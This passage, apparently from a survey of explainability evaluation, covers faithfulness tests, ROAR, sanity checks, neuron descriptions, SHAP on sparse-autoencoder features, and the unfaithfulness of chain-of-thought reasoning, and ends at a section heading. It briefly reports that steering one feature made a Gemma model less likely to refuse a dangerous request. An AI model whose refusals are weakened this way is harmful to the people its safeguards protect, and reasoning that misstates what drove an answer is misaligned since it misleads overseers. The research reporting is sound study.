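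Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The sum is the drop that the scores imply, and the other term is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. If the change deletes one randomly chosen feature, the infidelity for f at (1,1,1) is 0 for occlusion and 0.67 for the Shapley values. If all seven deletions are equally likely, the infidelities are the average squared errors above, and the Shapley values have the lower infidelity.

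Yeh and colleagues also showed that an ordinary least-squares fit gives the scores with the lowest infidelity for a given distribution of changes. For seven equally likely deletions of f, these scores are (1.25, 1.25, 1.25), with an infidelity of 0.36. This is lower than the infidelity of both established methods, although the scores don't predict the effect of any deletion exactly.

A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes several measures related to infidelity. The tester disturbs features one at a time, in groups of a fixed size or all at once, depending on the measure, and some measures use a correlation instead of the squared error. A correlation measures only whether larger implied drops go with larger actual drops, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. It can also change greatly with group size. For f, the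 correlation for occlusion is 1 when the tester deletes single features and −1 when the tester deletes pairs, because the pair with the highest total score, income and low debt, causes the smallest drop. The correlation for the Shapley values is undefined, because they imply the same drop for every group of a given size.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Other tests use only the order of the scores. In the deletion test, the tester removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. In the insertion test, the tester starts from a baseline, such as a blurred copy of a photograph, and restores features in the same order. With d features, the two results are

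deletion score = average of f(x without its top k features), for k = 0, 1, …, d

insertion score = average of f(baseline with the top k features of x restored), for k = 0, 1, …, d

Testers usually report the area under the curve, which is a slightly different average. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are better. For f, two rankings that both start with income give these results:

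| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, low debt, flag | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 1.25 | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1.25 |
| Income, flag, low debt | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1.00 |

The ranking that puts the flag ahead of low debt does better on the deletion test, because deleting income already removes the two-point bonus and deleting low debt next has no effect. The reverse order does better on the insertion test, because restoring income has no effect until low debt is restored too. Occlusion ranks the flag last. The Shapley values are tied, so the outcome depends on how the tester breaks ties.

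Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to a rationale R, which is a set of features, usually words, that an explanation picks out as the reason for a prediction. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 as part of a benchmark for language-processing models:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

In these tests, f is the probability the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the rationale. Sufficiency should be low, because the rationale should support the prediction by itself. When the explanation is a list of scores, testers can use the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and average the results.

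For the loan scorer, the rationale "income and the flag" has a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 2, while "income and low debt" has a comprehensiveness of 2 and a sufficiency of 1. The first does better on comprehensiveness and the second on sufficiency, where lower is better. Like occlusion, comprehensiveness can miss features that substitute for each other, such as two sentences in a film review that both praise the acting.

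### How far the tests can disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct a case in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favor a different explanation of the same output. Their model has four yes/no features and outputs 20 when all are present. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation's rationale is its two highest-scoring features.

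| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is measured here by deleting only one feature at a time, so an explanation that scores each of the four features by how much the output drops when that feature is deleted gets a perfect score. Yet the model outputs only 1 when given just the explanation's top two features. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

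Shanklin and colleagues put eight published tests into a common form to find out why they conflict. All eight check a claim about the model against its outputs, but they differ in which claim they take the explanation to make. A list of scores can be read as predicting the size of each change, as naming the features that the output depends on, or as naming features that are enough to support it. An explanation can be right on one reading and wrong on another. On this view, tests can conflict even when each measures faithfulness well, so better measurement won't remove the conflict.

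Sarpong and Commey cite evidence from Tomsett and colleagues that the problem also occurs in practice. Several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with each other, and a method that ranked first on one often ranked last on another. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, but anyone acting on the explanation must still decide which claim matters.

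### Inputs that the model never saw

All of these tests assume that the output changes because information has been removed. But a photograph with a large grey patch, or a sentence with every third word deleted, may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change only for that reason.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%.

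The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs. The original classifier failed because it had never learned to use images with so many pixels removed. A deletion test on such a model would make almost any ranking look good, because deleting enough pixels, whichever they are, ruins the output.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to solve this:

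1. Compute importance scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other percentages, and compare the results with those for a random ranking of the pixels.

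If the scores picked out the important pixels, a model trained without them should be less accurate than one trained with random pixels removed. The test takes a lot of computation. To evaluate 18 scoring methods on three collections of photographs, Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered data sets and five training runs on each.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal on every data set and at every percentage removed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The three methods also did no better than a Sobel filter, a fixed edge-finding formula that doesn't use the model. They had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

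Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad, didn't help. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal. The first squares the scores before averaging them, and the second takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the improvement, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

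### What retraining changes about the question

ROAR avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by testing a different model from the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the data set's key features.

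Suppose that loan repayment follows steady income exactly, that the postcode flag matches income for 90% of applicants, and that a poorly trained model uses only the flag. A true explanation identifies the flag as the important feature, but if a tester removes the flag and retrains, the new model will use income and be right every time. If the tester instead removes income, the feature identified by a false explanation, the new model has to use the flag and its accuracy is only 90%. ROAR therefore gives the false explanation a better score.

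Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. They fitted a linear model to data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. They deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which they treat as a wrong result, but with retraining it held up until only the four informative features were left.

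However, their formula for the data adds a shared source of noise to all 16 features, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel it. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The original model probably relied on the uninformative features in this way, so the early fall in accuracy correctly reflected what that model used. The retrained model could cancel the noise with the features that remained. The correct result depends on whether the tester wants to know what the model uses or what the data contain.

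ROAR can also miss redundant features, since accuracy may not fall until all the copies are gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove several different percentages of the features and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. Another difficulty, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out, is that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. For example, if an explainer always removes income from approved applicants and low debt from rejected ones, the new model can infer the decision from which fact is missing.

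### ROAR and blurred heat maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a heat map usually improves its ROAR result. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. If ROAR measured how much a map reveals about the model, blurring should never help.

They compared blurred and original maps from nine sources, mostly attribution methods, on three data sets with 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels removed. Blurring lowered accuracy after retraining, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of the 81 comparisons. Replacing each value in the map with the highest value nearby had the same effect in 74. On ROAD, a later variant meant to avoid some of ROAR's weaknesses, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

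A simpler experiment shows why blurring helps. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds, then retrained:

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of removal uses knowledge of the model, but blurred maps have an advantage because they remove pixels in clumps. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than one large hole. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since they tended to remove whole objects. Comparing only with random pixels is therefore too easy a test for methods with smooth maps. A fairer control would remove random regions of a similar shape.

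### Requiring changes that the model was trained to handle

An alternative to retraining for each explanation is to restrict the test to changes that the model already knows how to handle. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, mentioned earlier, does this with two conditions, for a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ:

- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, |actual change in output − change implied by the scores| ≤ ξ.
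- Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

This definition makes the choices in the loan example explicit. Suppose f's training data included all eight kinds of applicant, so every deletion is valid. If the family contains only single deletions, occlusion meets the definition with a tolerance of 0, and the Shapley values need 1. If the family contains all seven deletions, occlusion needs a tolerance of 2, and the Shapley values still need 1.

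Suppose that everyone in the training data had either both steady income and low debt or neither. Deleting only one of them creates an applicant unlike any in training, so the only valid deletions are the flag alone, income and low debt together, and all three. The Shapley values exactly predict the effects of these deletions, but so do the scores (2,0,1) and (0,2,1), which give all the credit for the bonus to income and to low debt respectively. No valid test can distinguish the three explanations, because income and low debt never varied separately in the training data.

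A tester can check agreement on any model they can run, but validity depends on how the developer trained the model. One solution is to hide random parts of the input during training, so that the model is used to incomplete inputs. The paper does this with a language model that learns to fill in masked words. Unlike ROAR, this method tests the model that people will use. But the hiding has to happen during training or fine-tuning, so it can't make the test valid for a finished model that nobody may alter. For such a model, Sarpong and Commey suggest filling the gaps with realistic values, which again requires a second model that somebody has to check.

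### Randomising the model

A cheaper check asks only whether the explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions for heat maps:

- Model randomisation replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. The heat map should change.
- Data randomisation shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training set. The heat map should differ from that of a network trained on the real labels.

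In the second check, for example, if a heat map of a CT scan stays the same after someone retrains the model on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be showing the relationship between the scan and the diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the model was randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. Such maps look convincing because they trace the outline of the object, which viewers expect to matter.

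The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when they included the sign of each score, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The formula for integrated gradients includes the difference between the input and the baseline, so the shape of the input can appear in the map whatever the model has learned. A person looking at the map could easily mistake an untrained network's explanation for a trained network's.

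Passing these checks is only weak evidence that a method explains the model. A method that assigned each pixel an arbitrary weight from the network would pass model randomisation without explaining anything. Failing is more informative, but whether a method fails may also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) applied the same idea to tasks where the researchers knew which part of the image determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did.

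### Planting a known rule

Those tasks used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. The researchers trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, then compared their heat maps with those of an untrained network. The trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label and clearly differed from the untrained network's. This suggests that guided backpropagation is sensitive to the model in some settings, despite its earlier failure.

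Bastings and colleagues developed a similar test for text. They added a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that reveals the label, confirmed that the trained model used it, and checked whether attribution methods ranked the word near the top. The confirmation is essential because a model may not learn the planted rule. For example, if the rule uses the postcode flag but the flag always matches income, the model may use income instead, and an attribution that ignores the flag would be correct.

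When testers plant a rule in the data, they know what the model should be using, which they don't know with ordinary data. This works best for simple questions, such as whether an explanation finds the one word that matters. Knowing the whole rule doesn't settle how to divide credit between features that interact, as f shows. Finding a planted word is also weak evidence that a method would find a more complicated rule that nobody planted.

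### Choosing a test for a loan refusal

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation claims, what rules it must satisfy and what people will use it for. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the "principal reasons" for the decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It is also meant to help applicants correct mistakes in their records and see where they fell short.

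Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using a version of Shapley values to choose the reasons given for refusing an applicant. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved one, divides the difference in score among groups of related features, and gives the groups with the largest shares as the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues test this on an invented applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

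The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, which ranks each of them below missed payments and credit inquiries. A notice that gives two reasons therefore names missed payments and credit inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

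Ranking the factors by single deletions would fix this case, but like occlusion it would give no credit to either of two bad factors when each alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat interactions, but they say the approved applicant used for comparison should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the rejected applicant fell short of it. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

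They advise anyone who reports a faithfulness result to state and defend the choices behind the test. This matters more when the lender picks both the explanation and the test, because Sarpong and Commey report that explanation methods can be made to give a reassuring picture of a biased model. When a notice draws on only a few factors, a lender or auditor can also avoid some of the difficulty by reporting the results of the deletions directly. Ten factors require 10 single deletions and 45 paired deletions, which a credit model can run almost instantly. The results would show the applicant that correcting the record of credit use is worth 4 points, which no method of dividing the score among the factors is guaranteed to show.

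## Checking an explanation against the model's internals

Deleting facts from an applicant's record shows how the score responds, but not the steps that produce it. Like the multiplying and look-up programs described at the start, two neural networks can compute f in different ways. Both of these use ReLUs:

- Network A: score = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x3
- Network B: score = x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x3

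Networks A and B both match f on all eight applicants. Network A has one ReLU unit, which is active only when the applicant has steady income and low debt, and which adds two points. Network B gives one point for steady income and one for low debt, and its two units subtract that point if the applicant has only one of the two. Since the networks' scores are identical, a tester has to look at the units to tell them apart.

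### Changing values inside a model

An activation is a unit's value for a particular input. Ablation replaces an activation, usually with 0 or its average, and steering adds a chosen amount to it. For the applicant (1,1,1), ablating network A's unit lowers the score from 3 to 1, while ablating both of network B's units changes nothing, because they are already at 0. For (1,0,1), adding 1 to network A's unit raises the score from 1 to 3, while adding 1 to network B's first unit lowers it from 1 to 0.

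Like deletion tests on inputs, these interventions can put the model in a state that it never reaches in normal use.

The units of a language model are also harder to interpret than these. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder to break a layer's activations down into features, and study those. They ablate or steer a feature by changing its value before the autoencoder rebuilds the activations from the features. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, even without edits, so a fair test compares the edited run with a run on unedited rebuilt activations.

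### Describing neurons in words

An ablation can show that a neuron matters, but somebody still has to work out what it responds to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this step. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that show the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short description of what activates it.
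2. GPT-4 simulates the neuron. It sees the description and some texts, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

score = correlation between predicted and real activations, over all tokens

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons.

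The descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The description "activates on full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

Even as accounts of what activates a neuron, the best descriptions were often wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on two sets of sentences. One set contained phrases that fit the description, and the other contained phrases that activated the neuron. They calculated:

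- Precision: of the phrases that fit the description, the share that activated the neuron. The average was 0.64.
- Recall: of the phrases that activated the neuron, the share that fit the description. The average was 0.50.

One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

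Huang and colleagues show how a description that is too broad can still get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If 1% of texts contain "2001", there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of the five random texts will, so the mistake will usually go unnoticed.

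The audit's recall test may be too strict, because it counts any activation above 0, however weak, whereas OpenAI claimed only that the high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The low precision is harder to excuse, since a neuron described as responding to days of the week should respond to "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way their descriptions suggest. For a neuron supposed to represent years, they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the model uses the neurons this way. Other neurons may carry the same information, in which case replacing one neuron's activation would have little effect. Even then, the description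 would mislead anyone who hopes to change the model's behaviour by editing that neuron.

### Shortcuts in the scoring

By 2025, researchers had extended automated descriptions to millions of sparse autoencoder features, and many had replaced simulation with easier tests. In a detection test, a language model reads the description and a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

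Chen found that a program can pass some of these tests without reading the description. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small. The texts in which a feature is active are short extracts, usually with the strongest activation on the middle token. Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" on 500 random features. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

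The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on inactive texts were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would not clearly beat the language models. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

The older simulation scores have a similar problem. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it can't have used this shortcut, but scores this high are possible without any knowledge of which words activate a neuron.

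Shuffling the descriptions among the features is a better check. Chen did this on ordinary web text with the peak activation at a random position. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contain information about the features. Chen also found no clear evidence that the position shortcut changes which features score best, although the test covered only 49 features. The shortcut mainly distorts the level of the scores, which people may compare across studies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline that produces them.

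Harder test cases help too, because they expose descriptions that are too broad. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models describe features and test each other's descriptions. The tests include random texts and texts in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

None of this shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. Chen cites a 2026 paper in which Heap and colleagues found that automated scores don't distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights. A unit in a random network may happen to respond to a particular word, and a description of that unit can be accurate even though the network can't do anything useful. Heat maps that barely change when a model's weights are randomised have the same weakness.

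### Agents that test their own descriptions

Newer systems let a language model run experiments before it settles on a description of a feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one such system, InterpAgent, and tests it on features of Google's Gemma-2 models. For each proposed description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and records the results. It then scores the description on seven measures and revises it. In one case, it replaced "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" with a description of informal French in texts about troubleshooting.

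Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would beat the original 80% of the time even if revising made no difference, because all five descriptions would be equally likely to come first. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and the result for GPT-4o mini is lower. The French example suggests that revision can help, but these percentages don't show that it usually does. Comparing the original with only the final revision, on new prompts, would be a fairer test.

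InterpAgent can also steer a feature to test whether it affects the output, but by default the result doesn't count towards the ranking. In one demonstration, lowering a feature's value made Gemma less likely to refuse a dangerous request, though it still refused an unrelated one. A description based only on what activates the feature could not have shown this effect.

*From Input to Output* (2026) makes such effects part of the explanation. Its agent writes one description of what activates a feature and another of how changing the feature affects the likelihood of different outputs. It then describes how the two are related, and a language model rates the evidence for that relationship from 1 to 5. This would help with the full-stop neuron, because capital letters and sentence counting should have different effects on the output. The agent's instructions forbid it to invent unobserved intermediate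 steps, so the steps between input and output remain unexplained.

Researchers often test agents that explain how several components work together by checking whether they reach the same conclusions as human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the experts' explanation may be subjective or incomplete, and that an agent may remember the published answer or make an informed guess. It proposes testing whether components that supposedly have the same role are interchangeable in the model, which doesn't require an expert explanation.

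### SHAP scores for features inside GPT-2

Descriptions don't show which features matter to a particular output. Attribution methods might, if researchers treat the features as inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on film-review sentences with GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 features. Their test has four steps:

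1. Train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the features and predicts whether a sentence is positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. Their accuracy was 76.1% and 73.5%.
2. Use SHAP to score how much each feature contributes to the probe's output.
3. Ablate or steer each feature inside GPT-2, and record how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.
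4. Calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, once for the size of the effects and once for their direction.

The table gives correlations for 116 features that were often active and that the linear probe used. The scores are averages over 2,000 sentences, and the effects come from steering at the last token. Results in bold remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

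| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| The linear probe's own weights | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| SHAP, neural probe | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | **0.28** | −0.05 |

SHAP weakly indicated which features had large effects but did not reliably indicate the direction of those effects. Even the results for size are fragile, since none of the correlations remained significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features. For the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them correctly identifies what drives the model.

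Averaging the scores over many sentences turned out to matter. On 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each sentence's own SHAP scores with the averaged ones, using ablation to measure the effects. At first, the sentence's own scores seemed much better at predicting the size of the effects, but this was mostly because they reflected which features were active. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features only, the average correlations were:

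| Probe and effect | Sentence's own scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear, direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural, size | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural, direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. This is to be expected for a linear probe, where a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation in the sentence and its average activation in the background data. Suppose the weight is 2 and the feature is on, with an activation of 1, in half of the background sentences and off in the rest. Its score is then +1 in sentences where it is on and −1 where it is off, and these cancel out over similar sentences. If the feature is on in 52% of the sentences being averaged, the average score is +0.04. At 48%, it is −0.04. The sign depends on which sentences are sampled, even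 though the feature always raises the probe's output. The size of the average still tends to increase with the weight, which may be why averaging didn't harm the results for size.

Averaged signed scores predicted direction poorly, and the linear probe's weights predicted it better. The sentence's own scores predicted it better than the averages did, but still weakly, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09.

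Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on pairs of sentences with a known difference. In 100 pairs, they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. In 100 others, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions, so the model did respond to the missing words.

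They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attribution detects a feature's presence better than its absence. Position might also explain the gap, because the scores use only the activations at the last token. The inserted word is always next to that token, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. Starting with the longer sentences and deleting the added clause would show which explanation is right.

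The study's main limitation is that SHAP explains the probe, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people want to know about the language model. The SHAP scores are exact for the linear probe, so errors in computing them can't explain the poor match. Apart from the effect of averaging, the mismatch probably arises because a probe can use a feature to recognise sentiment when GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose its next word. The results are therefore evidence against explaining GPT-2 through a probe, and don't show how well SHAP would work if it scored the features' effects on GPT-2's output directly.

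### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Scores for individual features don't show how the features affect one another. An attribution graph shows this with arrows between parts of the model, each numbered by how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input. For network A and the applicant (1,1,1), the graph might have arrows of strength 1 from income and from low debt to the unit, strength 2 from the unit to the score, and strength 1 from the postcode flag to the score.

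Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. The arrows for (1,1,1) don't reveal that the unit needs both facts, so they don't give the score for (1,0,1). A computational graph states the function at each step:

- unit = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- score = 2·unit + x3

A receiver can use these two lines to work out the score for any applicant. Bushnaq and colleagues produced only attribution graphs for their own language model, so they call their explanations incomplete.

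The numbers on the arrows can also be wrong. Researchers often calculate them from gradients, which can understate importance where an output has levelled off. This can happen in an attention head, which uses a function called softmax to turn its scores for the earlier words into weights:

weight of word i = e^(score of word i) / Σ e^(score of word j)

If two words have scores of 10 and 0, softmax gives the first a weight of about 0.99995. The softmax is then saturated, meaning that small changes in the scores barely affect the weight. Its slope is about 0.000045, so a gradient-based estimate predicts that lowering the first score from 10 to 0 will reduce the weight by 0.00045. The weight actually falls to 0.5, because both words now have the same score. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100. An arrow based on it would make a decisive part of the model look irrelevant, a mistake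 that ablating that part would reveal.

### How complete an internal account must be

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to explain the weights of a language model instead of its activations. They trained a small model with 67 million parameters and split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Researchers can study a piece by looking at when the model needs it.

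Reproducing the model's outputs with the necessary pieces doesn't show that the pieces are real parts of its method. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training text, each giving the right output for its own text and switched off for all others. These pieces would match every training output, but they would form a look-up table with no relation to how the model works.

To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model still work when any combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces is removed, not just all of them at once. This includes combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. The look-up table fails this test because pieces invented for other texts would interfere as soon as they were switched on. Under this rule, two pieces that cancel each other out also count as necessary, because removing only one has an effect even though removing both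 does not.

Their own account only partly meets this standard. When the model runs on only the pieces it is supposed to need, it predicts text about as well as the original model did 8% to 12% of the way through training. They also used a program to search for harmful combinations of ablations, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones (0 means no change). The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320 steps.

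*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, argues that claims about a model's internals should be causal and falsifiable. Researchers could then use these claims to predict where a model will fail and to correct the cause. Bushnaq and colleagues regard a full explanation as an algorithm essentially equivalent to the model's own.

But they don't think an explanation has to survive every possible ablation. With enough search, an adversary can combine tiny effects from thousands of pieces that hardly matter in normal use, so requiring this would rule out short explanations that are right in nearly every case. They pragmatically suggest that an explanation should hold for the ablations researchers are likely to perform and the inputs they care about. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

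One of their experiments shows that an incomplete account can be enough to change a model's behavior. They found a piece that the model needed at the start of emoticons, and edited it by hand so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave better results, and they had chosen the task because it looked easy. Similarly, MechaRule's rules can predict when replacing a neuron will change an answer, without describing how the model does arithmetic.

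The pragmatic standard is reasonable, provided researchers name the ablations and inputs before they run the test. Otherwise they can narrow the standard until their explanation passes. How complete the explanation must be also depends on the claim. Finding one unit that carries an applicant's postcode and changes the decision when ablated may be enough to show that a loan model uses the postcode. But an auditor who claims that the model doesn't use it has to rule out every route from the postcode to the decision, and can't do that with an explanation that leaves out much of what the model does.

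## When a language model explains itself in words

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, without reading its activations or fitting a surrogate. The reply, called a self-explanation, is usually easy to follow, but it can be plausible without being faithful.

Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model can write its reasons at two points:

- After the answer: it writes "refuse" and then a justification.
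- Before the answer: it works through the application step by step and then writes "refuse". Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the model writes "refuse" and then justifies it, the justification can't have influenced the refusal, because the model had already written its decision. Reasoning that comes before the decision can influence it, because it is part of the text the model uses to produce the decision.

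A model's written reasoning may not affect its answer. When the model assesses an application, the application alone may be enough to make it write "refuse", whatever the reasoning contains. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds that influence and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A justification that had no influence on the answer may still be true, and reasoning that did influence it may leave out something important.

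### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

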